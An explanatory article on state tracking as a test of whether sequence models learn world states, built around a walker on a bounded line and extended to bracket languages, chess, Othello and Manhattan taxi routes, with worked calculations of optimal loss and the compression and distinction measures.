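# Bounded walks on a line and other small state-tracking tasks as tests of whether models learn world states

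## What is state tracking, and why study it in a world with five positions?

State tracking is the task of working out the current situation in a world from a record of the changes to it. One of the smallest examples is a walker on a line with a few positions. At each step the walker moves one place left, moves one place right or stays put, and an observer who sees only the list of moves must say where the walker is. Machine learning researchers give this task to sequence models, the family of programs that includes large language models. People disagree about whether a program that learns to continue sequences also learns something about the world those sequences describe, and researchers can check this for the walker on a line.

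In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who helped turn the line into a test of this kind, explains it with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out what it is doing, "right", "left" or "stay", and on the last pad it can only stay or go back. A listener hears the calls but doesn't know how many pads there are.

With enough calls, the listener can infer both the frog's position and the number of pads, though the frog announces only its moves. Suppose the frog starts on the leftmost pad and the listener knows it. The frog's position is then one, plus the number of "rights", minus the number of "lefts". After "right, right, stay, left, right", the frog is on pad 3. The number of pads takes longer to infer. If there are five, the listener's count reaches 5 repeatedly but never reaches 6. If there were a sixth pad and the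 frog chose at random among the moves open to it, about a third of the calls from pad 5 would be "right". The probability of twenty calls from pad 5 without a single "right" would then be about three in ten thousand.

### States, rules and the models that read the moves

Each call is a token, the unit in which a sequence model reads and writes. A language model's tokens are words or pieces of words, while the line has only three possible tokens. Most of a large language model's training is next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model trained this way on the line receives the moves but is never given the positions.

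The state of a world consists of the facts about it that, with the coming moves, fix everything that happens next. On the line that is the walker's position and nothing else, since the route by which the walker got to position 3 makes no difference to what can happen from there. A finite set of states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input together make up a finite automaton. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the rule as

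$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after $t$ moves, $\sigma_t$ is the move at step $t$ and $\delta$ is the transition rule. For a line with S positions, numbered 1 to S, "right" adds one to the state, "left" subtracts one and "stay" leaves it alone. That settles everything except the ends. In the legal-move walk, which is the frog's, moves off either end never occur in the data. In the clamped walk any move may occur, and a move off the end leaves the walker where it is.

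Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, apply the same scheme to a much bigger world, taxi routes across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines state tracking as the ability to follow information about entities or variables over a long context, and treats it as necessary for understanding discourse, documents and code. For example, if a program sets x to 4, later adds 5 to it and then swaps x with y, a reader has to keep track of both values through every line to know what the program prints.

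Recurrent models and transformers process a sequence of moves very differently. A recurrent model has a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token. The update has the same form as the automaton's rule, combining the old memory with the new token to produce the new memory, so the model can solve the line task by storing the position and changing it with each move. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no running memory of this sort. It processes all earlier tokens at once through attention, an operation that combines information from different places in the sequence, and it does this in a fixed number of layers. With 12 layers and 100 moves, a transformer cannot use a separate layer for each move, so it has to compute the position some other way, for instance by counting all the "rights" and "lefts" together.

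### Two claims in one phrase

The claim that a network "has a world model" of the line may be about the network's behavior or about its internals, and the two claims need different evidence.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave an exact behavioural definition of what it means for a model to recover the automaton. After every possible history, the model must be able to generate a continuation exactly when the world permits it. On the line, such a model would never send the frog off the last pad or rule out a move that was open. They prove that a model meets this definition if it gets the set of permitted next tokens right after every history. But a model can offer valid next tokens in almost every state while holding no information about the state. In their example, a version of Connect Four, two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that always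 gives each column a probability of one seventh offers a valid next move in more than 99% of states.

A similar gap appears in a large model. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the opening moves of real chess games and had it write out the resulting board. They then drew random four-move continuations that were legal from the model's board and checked whether they were also legal on the true board. About 60% were for games cut off after five moves, compared with about 1.5% for the longest games, cut off after 50. The probability of a legal next move stayed near one throughout, so a claim about a model's behaviour has to specify which behaviour was tested.

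Other researchers use "world model" only for something inside the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can recover a description of the world from the network's internal activity. To keep this from being trivial, they also require that the description not be just as easy to recover from the input or the output. To count as causal, it must also affect what the network produces. The walk on a line shows why the input condition matters. In the legal-move walk, the position is one plus the number of "rights" minus the number of "lefts", so a linear function can compute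 it from the list of moves without the network.

Networks that pass the same behavioural tests can differ in how they represent states internally. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next letter in strings from a grammar with a handful of states. Tested on 70,000 random strings, it accepted every grammatical one and rejected all the others. With only three hidden units (the units that hold its memory), the network's activity patterns fell into clusters that matched the grammar's states. Networks with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests without clear clusters, because they also kept traces of the route to each state.

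It seems best to use "world model" broadly, for whatever in a model plays the part of the world's states and rules, and to say each time whether the evidence is behaviour or internal activity.

### Why so small a world

We can't write down the true state that ordinary text describes. For example, a novel has no list of who knows what on page 200. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses chess because its rules are deterministic and the exact board is available after every move.

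In a walk on a line with five positions, a short program can compute the true position at every step. Five positions and three moves make fifteen combinations, thirteen of them legal, and a researcher can test every one many times. No position is rare, because a walker who chooses at random among the legal moves spends, in the long run, 2/13 of the time at each end and 3/13 at each of the three middle positions.

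One can also calculate the best possible prediction. For that random walker, the correct probabilities are one half for each of the two moves open at an end, and one third for each move elsewhere. Even a predictor with perfect information about the position would therefore name the next move correctly only 5 times in 13, or about 38%. A model that always answers "stay" gets the same score, because "stay" is legal everywhere and as likely as any other open move. The accuracy of the top guess therefore can't distinguish a model that tracks the position perfectly from one that ignores it, so one has to look at the probabilities the model assigns. This problem is easy to miss in a world too large for the calculation.

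Small tasks also take little compute, so researchers can train many models on them. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 small tasks. Nobody can do that with the largest language models, but with small ones a researcher can change one thing, such as the number of positions or the type of network, then train again and see what difference it makes.

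Small worlds also avoid a problem with testing large language models, which may have already read the answers. A network trained only on random walks has read nothing else, and it cannot have memorised the test walks whole. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million moves of training data in walks of 100 moves, or about 100,000 walks. On five positions there are more than 10<sup>43</sup> legal walks of that length, far too many for the kind of lookup table that is feasible for tic-tac-toe.

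Researchers who study agents reason similarly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, chose simple physical environments, including a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, because reward measures only whether the agent succeeds, not whether it has learned the dynamics. Researchers dispute how far conclusions from such small worlds apply to large models.

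### How the line became a test

Experiments like that of Cleeremans and colleagues began a long tradition of training networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Delétang and colleagues continued this tradition, and one of their tasks, Cycle Navigation, is a close forerunner of the line task. An agent starts at position 0 on a ring of five and gets a list of instructions to stay or to increase or decrease its position, and the network has to give the final position. The networks trained on lists of up to 40 instructions and were tested on lists of 41 to 500, to measure length generalization, which is whether a network stays correct on sequences longer than those it trained on. The best recurrent networks scored 100% and the best transformer scored 61.9%, where guessing gives 20%.

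A ring has no ends, so all three moves are possible from every position. If the moves are random, knowing the position doesn't help a model predict the next move, so Delétang and colleagues had to supply the final positions as answers. On a line with ends, a walker at an end can't move past it, so the position affects which moves can come next.

Work on chess had already shown how much a model could learn from moves alone. Toshniwal and colleagues trained transformers only on game records, in a notation that gives each move as a starting square and an ending square. This let them test a model without examining its internal activity. If the model is given the game so far plus the square f1, its next token predicts where the piece on f1 will move. After training on 200,000 games, the model predicted a legal ending square 97.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% after 15,000 games. They also trained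 a variant on records that occasionally included a letter for the type of piece, so that they could prompt it with a letter and get back a square. Even for pieces other than the one about to move, it named a square that held a movable piece of that type 99.6% of the time. Later work on networks trained on the board game Othello also looked for the board state in the networks' internal activity.

Liu and colleagues include the clamped line, under the name "gridworld", alongside counters, memory units and a Rubik's Cube. They asked whether a transformer with few layers can simulate an automaton, that is, give the state after every move, and they trained it with the true states as labels. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network without those labels, by next-token prediction on legal-move walks with two to five positions, and asked what the networks had learned about the position.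 On five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal, but always predicting "stay" would achieve the same result. They therefore used a harder test, the inductive bias probe, which checks whether a model's guesses on small new tasks follow the true position. The guesses followed it well on the shortest lines and less well as positions were added. MIT's article attributes the difficulty to added dimensions, but the paper only lengthened a single line.

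*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* has since sorted state-tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty by the algebra of their updates. On a clamped line of five positions, four "rights" in a row bring the walker to the right end from anywhere and a fifth changes nothing, whereas on a ring every further step in the same direction moves the walker. Tasks in which repetition always stops changing the state eventually, as it does on the line, belong to a lower level than the ring. The transformers' poor score on Cycle Navigation is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a poor score on the line.

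## How is a walk on a bounded line turned into a test?

To build a test from the line, a researcher first has to choose between the legal-move walk and the clamped walk, which differ only at the ends. The transition rule of the legal-move walk is

$$\delta(q,\text{right})=q+1 \text{ for } q<S,\qquad \delta(q,\text{left})=q-1 \text{ for } q>1,\qquad \delta(q,\text{stay})=q,$$

with no entry for "right" at position S or for "left" at position 1. In the clamped walk every move has an entry at every position:

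$$\delta(q,\text{right})=\min(q+1,\,S),\qquad \delta(q,\text{left})=\max(q-1,\,1),\qquad \delta(q,\text{stay})=q.$$

The minimum and maximum matter only at the ends, where they turn a step off the line into a "stay".

### Where counting works and where it fails

In the legal-move walk, the frog's count always gives the position. If $R_t$ and $L_t$ are the numbers of "rights" and "lefts" in the first $t$ moves, then

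$$q_t = 1 + R_t - L_t.$$

The final position of a legal walk depends only on how many of each move it contains, not on their order. For example, "right, right, left, stay" and "right, stay, right, left" both end on position 2. Order does affect whether a walk is legal, as no walk can open with "left".

In the clamped walk the order matters. Take five positions and the moves left, left, right, right, right, left, right, right, right:

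| Step | Move | Count (1 + rights − lefts) | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | left | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | right | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | left | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | right | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | right | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | right | 4 | 5 |

The count ends at 4, but the walker is on 5. The first two "lefts" did not move the walker, so subtracting them made the count two too low. The last "right" did not move the walker either, and adding it reduced the error to one.

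In the clamped walk, six "rights" followed by three "lefts" end on 2. A legal-move walk can contain the same moves only in a different order, such as right, right, right, left, right, left, right, left, right, which takes the walker through positions 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4. Every legal order of these moves ends on 4.

Such wasted moves are common. A walker who picks uniformly among the three moves on a clamped line of five positions spends a fifth of the time at each position in the long run. Two moves in 15 are then wasted, or about 13 in a walk of 100. A count that restarts whenever the walker is at an end gives the right position, because every move after the last such visit has its full effect. But to restart at the right moments, a model must already detect when the walker is at an end.

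### Generating the walks

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues used the legal-move walk with all three tokens. The walker starts at position 1, chooses uniformly among the moves legal at its current position, and stops after 100 moves. They used 10 million tokens for training and held out another 100,000, or about 1,000 walks. They trained separate networks for lines of two, three, four and five positions.

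These rules fix how often the walker visits each position. Give every position a weight equal to its number of legal moves. On five positions the weights are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 13, so the shares should be 2/13 at each end and 3/13 at each inner position. To check this, compare the traffic between neighbours. From position 1 the walker steps right half the time, so steps from 1 to 2 make up 2/13 × 1/2 = 1/13 of all moves. From position 2 it steps left a third of the time, and 3/13 × 1/3 is also 1/13. The traffic between any two inner neighbours balances in the same way, so the shares stay put once the walker has reached them. For S positions the weights add up to 3S − 2, and the shares are

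$$\frac{2}{3S-2}\ \text{at each end},\qquad \frac{3}{3S-2}\ \text{at each inner position}.$$

Each of the 13 legal combinations of position and move therefore makes up 1/13 of the data. "Right" and "left" are each legal at four positions, so each accounts for 4/13 of the tokens, while "stay" is legal at five and accounts for 5/13.

These are long-run figures, in which each end gets 15.4% of the visits. In walks of 100 moves that all start at the left end, the left end gets about 17% and the right end about 14%.

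On a line of S positions, the walker needs an average of (S − 1)(3S − 2)/2 moves to first reach the right end. With five positions the average is 26 moves, so most walks of 100 moves visit both ends. With 20 positions it is 551, so most walks of 100 moves would stop before the walker reached the far end, and a network trained on them would have little evidence of where the line stops. A longer line therefore needs longer walks, or a poor score may reflect missing evidence about the far end.

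### The same walk written in brackets

Without "stay", a legal walk can be written as a string of brackets familiar from formal language theory, with an opening bracket for each "right" and a closing bracket for each "left". The number of brackets still open is the position minus one. "Left" at position 1 would close a bracket that was never opened, and "right" at position S would nest the brackets more than S − 1 deep. On three positions, the walk right, right, left, right, left, left becomes (()()), and the walker passes through 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1.

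Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, define a language they call Dyck-(k,m). It contains the well-nested strings of k types of bracket in which the number of open brackets,

$$d(w_{1:t}) = \text{opening brackets so far} - \text{closing brackets so far},$$

never exceeds m. With one type of bracket and m = S − 1 this is the line. A finished string has to close everything it opened, so the finished strings are the walks that end back on position 1, and every other legal walk is the beginning of such a string.

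With a for an opening bracket, b for a closing one and a star for "any number of repetitions", the lines of two and three positions are (ab)\* and (a(ab)\*b)\*. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses these two as its examples of bounded nesting. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, build the whole family by repeating one step:

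$$D_n = (a\,D_{n-1}\,b)^*,\qquad D_0 = \text{the empty string}.$$

The line of S positions is $D_{S-1}$.

Because of this translation, results about brackets also apply to the line. Hewitt and colleagues bounded the depth because people rarely nest clauses more than three deep, which would correspond to a line of four positions. The bound also allows a finite automaton to recognise the language, whereas unlimited nesting needs unlimited memory. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers easily recognised one type of bracket nested to any depth but had trouble with simpler bounded relatives. Performance fell as the languages rose on a standard scale of complexity, on which the line of S positions has level S − 1.

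When there are two types of bracket, counting the open ones is no longer enough. A model must also track the type open at each level, because a closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. With depth up to four, one type gives five states and two types give 31. Liu and colleagues included this 31-state version among their tasks and sampled only legal brackets, as in the legal-move walk.

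Without a "stay" move, every legal move changes the position by exactly one, so the walker is on an odd position after an even number of moves and on an even position after an odd number. On two positions the only possible walk alternates right and left, and a model can give the position from the step number alone. On three positions the step number determines the position half the time. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a task built on the repeating pattern abab, where the correct answers followed from the step number, and they added a harder variant in which half the inputs were random strings. In the clamped walk, a step off the end leaves the walker in place, just as "stay" would, and they report that omitting the "stay" token there made no difference to the difficulty.

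### What to train the network on

Plain next-token prediction works for the legal-move walk but not for the clamped walk with uniformly random moves, for the same reason it doesn't work for the ring in Cycle Navigation. For the clamped walk, the experimenter must supply another kind of answer.

Liu and colleagues supplied the true state after every move, the most informative answer available. In a harder variant with nine positions, they gave the network only whether the walker was at an end. Both ends carry the same label, so the label alone doesn't identify the walker's position. To predict later labels, a model has to track which end the walker is at, because a "right" takes it away from one end and leaves it at the other. The model also has to track how far away the ends are. Transformers and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, scored 100% on this variant. For comparison, if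 left and right are equally likely, a walker on nine clamped positions is at an end 2/9 of the time, so a model that always answers "no" scores about 78%.

Bhattamishra and colleagues used an intermediate task in which the network had to predict, after every symbol, which symbols in the alphabet could legally come next. A single training label at position 5 marks "right" as impossible, whereas a network that sees only sampled moves must infer this from many visits in which "right" doesn't appear. Both kinds of training can teach a network the same legal moves, but they need different amounts of data.

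A network can also be shown only some of the true states during training. Liu and colleagues revealed each state with a fixed probability, on a task in which the moves rearrange five objects. The LSTM performed well at every probability they tried, but the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution when few states were revealed. A low score in this setting may therefore reflect how a network learns more than what it could represent.

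The scoring method also matters. Liu and colleagues report the share of individual states a network gets right, while Bhattamishra and colleagues report the share of sequences it completes without a mistake. If mistakes were independent, a network with 99% accuracy per state would get through only about 37% of 100-move walks without one.

### Line length, walk length and held-out walks

Adding positions makes the task harder. With two or three positions, each has its own set of legal moves, but with four or more, some inner positions share the same set. The model also has more positions to tell apart. In the clamped walk, Liu and colleagues' best one-layer transformer got 99.9% of the states right with four positions and 92.2% with nine, though with two layers the score was 100% for both.

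There are too many possible 100-move walks for a model to memorise them whole, and Liu and colleagues also generated new ones throughout training. Longer walks worked for most of their tasks, but training on them was unstable and took a lot of compute.

The first few moves of a walk do repeat, however. On five positions there are only 95 legal openings of five moves, and the rarest turns up about 600 times in 100,000 random walks, so a network could answer from memory after five moves. After 20 moves there are more than 300 million possible openings, and a held-out walk will hardly ever begin the same way as a training walk. A score averaged over all steps mixes the two cases, so it helps to report accuracy by step.

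*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) deliberately validates its networks on every possible sequence, including all those used in training. The networks see at most eight moves of a walk on a grid, with four possible moves at each step, so there are at most 65,536 full-length sequences. Validation weights each sequence by its exact probability. This measures how close a network comes to the best possible prediction, but the paper notes that it doesn't measure generalization.

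A subtler kind of overlap affects the inductive bias probe, which compares a model's predictions for histories that share a state. In the board game Othello, two randomly sampled games that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model that only detected reorderings would seem to track the board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues listed all legal ten-move openings, picked a board that many of them reach, and used the 210 openings that lead to it. These openings are all reorderings of one another, so detecting reorderings no longer helps.

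This problem affects the line less, because "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2 but are not reorderings of each other. But in the legal-move walk the running count and the position are the same number, so no set of legal walks can distinguish a model that counts from one that stores the position. In the clamped walk, the count and the position can differ.

Testing on longer walks can also separate a model that stores the position from one that counts "rights" and "lefts" separately. On five positions, about 31 of the first 100 moves are "rights", and about 308 of the first 1,000. The counts therefore grow beyond those in training, while the position still takes one of the same five values. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. On a language that interleaves two independent types of bracket,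 a transformer with standard position information fell from 100% at the training lengths to 85.2% and then 63.3%, while the LSTM stayed at 100%. Without explicit position information, the transformer scored 100% and 93.0% on the two longer ranges, so a failure on longer sequences does not necessarily mean that the network lacks the state.

A test can also keep the length the same and change how often each move occurs. Liu and colleagues did this with a two-state counter that flips whenever the input is 1. Ones made up half the training inputs, and the transformers' accuracy dropped as the share of ones in the test inputs moved away from half, even though the counter's rules stayed the same. The equivalent on the line is a walk in which "right" occurs more often than "left".

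### Harder worlds

The simplest extension adds a second dimension. Liu and colleagues describe a grid in which each move changes one of two coordinates or does nothing, and a move past an edge leaves the walker in place. With five positions along each axis, the grid has 25 states. The coordinates don't affect each other, so the task amounts to tracking positions on two separate lines from one list of moves.

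Adding a destination changes the task more, because the state then includes the number of moves left as well as the position. In the grid-walker study, the walker starts at the origin of a grid without edges and must reach a fixed point in exactly 20 moves. All routes that arrive on time are equally likely. If the destination is four squares to the left, the next move is "left" with probability 4/9 when twelve moves remain, but it must be "left" when only four remain. The study also includes a version with two possible destinations and one with obstacles. In the version with obstacles, three squares have the same next-move probabilities, because the walker can only go up or down from each, with equal probability, but only one of the three is the destination.

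A task that involves rearranging objects has no ends. Five objects have 120 possible orders, and each move swaps or rotates some of the objects. On the clamped line, enough "right" moves in a row lead to the right end from any position, so earlier moves stop mattering. No sequence of rearrangements has this effect, so the current order depends on every move since the start.

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, compares performance on versions of the same sequence at different levels of difficulty. The hardest level mixes swaps between variables with assignments of new values. Suppose a is 4, b is 9 and the sequence swaps them. One level down, the program instead adds 5 to a and 95 to b, counting modulo 100, which gives the same result. On the next level, it assigns 9 to a and 4 to b directly. On the lowest,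 it reassigns each variable its initial value, so the values never change. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same, so a difference in score between levels is hard to attribute to length or layout. The networks were trained on 8 to 256 updates and tested on up to 64,000.

Computing the true answer still takes little computation in such worlds. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a simple text pattern picked out the swapped pair in each line, and a program carried out the swaps. Together they solved all 15 test documents, with a median time of about a quarter of a millisecond at 1,000 swaps.

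Board games are the largest worlds for which a program can still supply the exact state. Vafa and colleagues' Othello data are built in much the same way as the line data, with 60 possible tokens, at most 60 moves per game, 20 million training games and 3.8 million held out. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) train on 10 million real chess games and ask for the full state after every move. Their state has 75 parts: the 64 squares and 11 other facts, such as whose turn it is and which castling moves remain available. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 are right. The state is still incomplete, because a draw by repetition depends on earlier positions.

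Walker and Lyons argue that small, regular tasks can hide failures, since a larger model can memorise much of the problem or find a shortcut specific to it. Their results suggest that the choice of test sequences matters at least as much as the size of the world. On held-out human games, scores had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but on games of random legal moves, the types of network still differed at about 43 million. The random games were cut to the same lengths as the human games because they tend to run longer, and a network might otherwise fail on them for that reason alone. In the line recipe, the same random walker produces the training and held-out walks, so the held-out walks correspond to the human games, the easier of these two tests.

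## How much of the position must a model know to predict the next move?

To predict a single move as well as possible, a model needs to know only whether the walker is at the left end, the right end or in between. But it has to work out the walker's position to know this after every move. The usual test of such models doesn't measure either kind of knowledge very well.

### Is the top prediction legal?

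Toshniwal and colleagues used this test on chess. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues used it on the line with five networks: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that carries a fixed-size memory like the first two. All five scored 100%, but so would a model that always answers "stay".

The test is lenient on the line because a model can fail it only at the ends. A model that always answers "right" is wrong only when the walker is on position 5, so it scores 11/13, or 85%. A model that picks one of the three moves at random scores 90%.

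Toshniwal and colleagues also used a stricter score called R-Precision. If R moves are legal, it is the share of the model's R highest-ranked predictions that are legal. For a bishop that can reach five squares, for example, R is 5, so the score covers the model's top five squares. On the line, R is 2 at an end and 3 elsewhere. Ignoring history lowers a model's score only slightly. If the model always ranks "stay" first, "right" second and "left" third, it loses half a point at position 5 and nothing anywhere else, so it scores 12/13, or 92%.

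Another option is to test the worst case. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence. They trained 24 chess models and had an adversary play White against each, using only legal moves. One model, trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the legal move that the model rated most probable. It did so in 97% of games when White chose the legal move that most raised the probability of an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. Soundness is a demanding standard in chess because no move is legal in every position, whereas on the line a model that always answers "stay" is sound.

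### What is the position worth?

The usual score for a model's probabilities is its loss. If a model gives probability $p$ to the move that actually comes next, its loss on that move is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 0 when $p = 1$, 1 bit when $p = 1/2$ and 1.585 bits when $p = 1/3$. If a model is certain of "stay" and the walker moves, its loss is infinite.

The best predictor loses 1 bit on each move from an end and 1.585 bits on each move from anywhere else. On five positions, 4/13 of the moves start from an end, so its average loss is

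$$\tfrac{4}{13}\cdot 1+\tfrac{9}{13}\cdot\log_2 3\approx 1.405 \text{ bits per move}.$$

A predictor that ignores history can do no better than use the overall shares of the moves (5/13 for "stay" and 4/13 for each of the others). Its loss is about 1.577 bits. Tracking the position therefore saves about 0.17 bits per move, or 17 bits over a walk of 100 moves. That is a large difference in total, as it makes a typical walk more than 100,000 times as probable under the better model. Per move, though, it is easy to overlook, and it shrinks as the line gets longer:

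| Positions | Best possible loss | Best loss without history | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.251 | 1.557 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 1.351 | 1.571 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 1.405 | 1.577 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 1.501 | 1.583 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 1.545 | 1.585 | 0.040 |

The walker's position affects the next move only at the ends of the line, and on a long line the walker is rarely there. With 20 positions, a model that ignores history comes within 3% of the best possible loss.

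Simple statistics of recent moves don't help much either. Suppose a model on the five-position line looks only at the last move. After a "right", the walker is equally likely to be on 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the probability of another "right" falls from 4/13 to 1/4. Using the last move lowers the loss to about 1.565 bits, which achieves only 7% of the available saving.

### Positions that look alike one step ahead

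The best predictor gives the same probabilities on positions 2, 3 and 4. Vafa and colleagues call the grouping of states by their legal next moves the next-token partition, and they later found signs that trained networks group positions this way. On a line of S positions the groups are

$$\{1\},\qquad \{2,\dots,S-1\},\qquad \{S\}.$$

With two positions the middle group is empty, so there are two groups. With three positions, each group contains a single position. From four positions on there are still three groups, and the middle one grows with the line. The next-token partition therefore matches the true states only on lines of up to three positions, and an experiment on such a line can't distinguish a model that tracks the position from one that tracks only the group.

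A predictor given the current group before every move would reach the best possible loss, which is 1.405 bits on five positions. Giving it the exact position as well would not improve its next prediction.

However, a model can't track the group by storing only the group. If the walker is in the middle group and moves left, it may now be on 1, 2 or 3, and on 1 another "left" would be illegal. On five positions, a predictor given only the walker's previous group and its last move has a loss of about 1.475 bits, so it gets only 59% of the saving. To get the rest, it needs the walker's distance from each end.

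### A definition of state that doesn't mention positions

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves but not the same longer continuations. "Left, left" is legal from 3 but not from 2, and "right, right" is legal from 3 but not from 4. Looking two moves ahead is therefore enough to tell all five positions apart.

Longer lines require looking further ahead. With nine positions, one move ahead leaves 2 to 8 in a single group, two moves leave 3 to 7, three moves leave 4 to 6, and four moves separate them all. In general, for positions $p<q$, the shortest continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other has

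$$\min(p,\; S-q+1)$$

moves. It consists either of $p$ "lefts", which take a walker on $p$ off the line, or of $S-q+1$ "rights", which do the same to a walker on $q$. Positions 10 and 11 on a line of 20 look alike until the tenth move.

This way of telling states apart works for any finite automaton. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. "Right" and "right, right, left" are equivalent because both end on position 2, but "right" and "right, right" are not, because "left, left" is legal only after the second. Using this definition, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a finite automaton can recognise the legal sequences if and only if the histories form a finite number of equivalence classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

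The classes can serve as states because equivalent histories remain equivalent after the same next move. An automaton with fewer states would have to put two histories from different classes into the same state. It would then treat them alike and be wrong about some continuation that is legal after only one of them.

On the legal-move walk, the legal histories form S classes, one for each position. All illegal sequences form one more class, since no continuation can make them legal again. If the line had no right end, there would be infinitely many classes, because after n "rights" the walker could go left at most n times. No finite automaton could then recognise the legal walks.

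According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state if they have the same legal futures. We can therefore test whether a model has learned the states by comparing the futures it allows after different histories, without knowing how it represents them.

### Compression and distinction

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. A trained network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so they first had to define which continuations a model accepts. In their main tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the sequence a probability above a threshold of $\epsilon = 0.01$.

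Take two histories, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Let $D_W$ be the set of continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $D_m$ be the set that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The boundary is the part of such a set in which the difference appears only at the last token. If $s_1$ ends on position 3 and $s_2$ on position 2, the true boundary $B_W$ contains "left, left" and "stay, left, left" but not "left, left, stay", where the second move already settled the matter. With $B_m$ for the model's boundary, the two basic scores are

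$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap D_m|}{|B_W|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D_W|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of the true differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The compression measure uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. These histories have no true difference, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The distinction measure uses pairs that lead to different states, and it consists of precision and recall. A model needs to do well on both measures. For example, a model that always answers "stay" treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0.

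### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They used the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination, a list of turns in eight compass directions and an end token. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

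They built three datasets. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and dropoff points. The second had 31 million shortest paths on maps with random delays added to the streets, and the third had 91 million random walks. The transformer trained on the first dataset had 89 million parameters, and the other two transformers had 1.5 billion each.

By the usual standards all three did very well. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. Linear probes recovered the current intersection from the networks' activity for 91%, 92% and 99% of examples. The new measures gave a different picture:

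| Training routes | Legal top prediction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Continuation length mattered for the same reason as on the line. The random-walk model's compression score was perfect with single-token continuations but fell to 50% with full-length ones.

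The scores also matched how well the models handled detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

They found a similar contrast in Othello. Two existing transformers both predicted legal moves well, but the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence about which bad moves are legal. They also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. It solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

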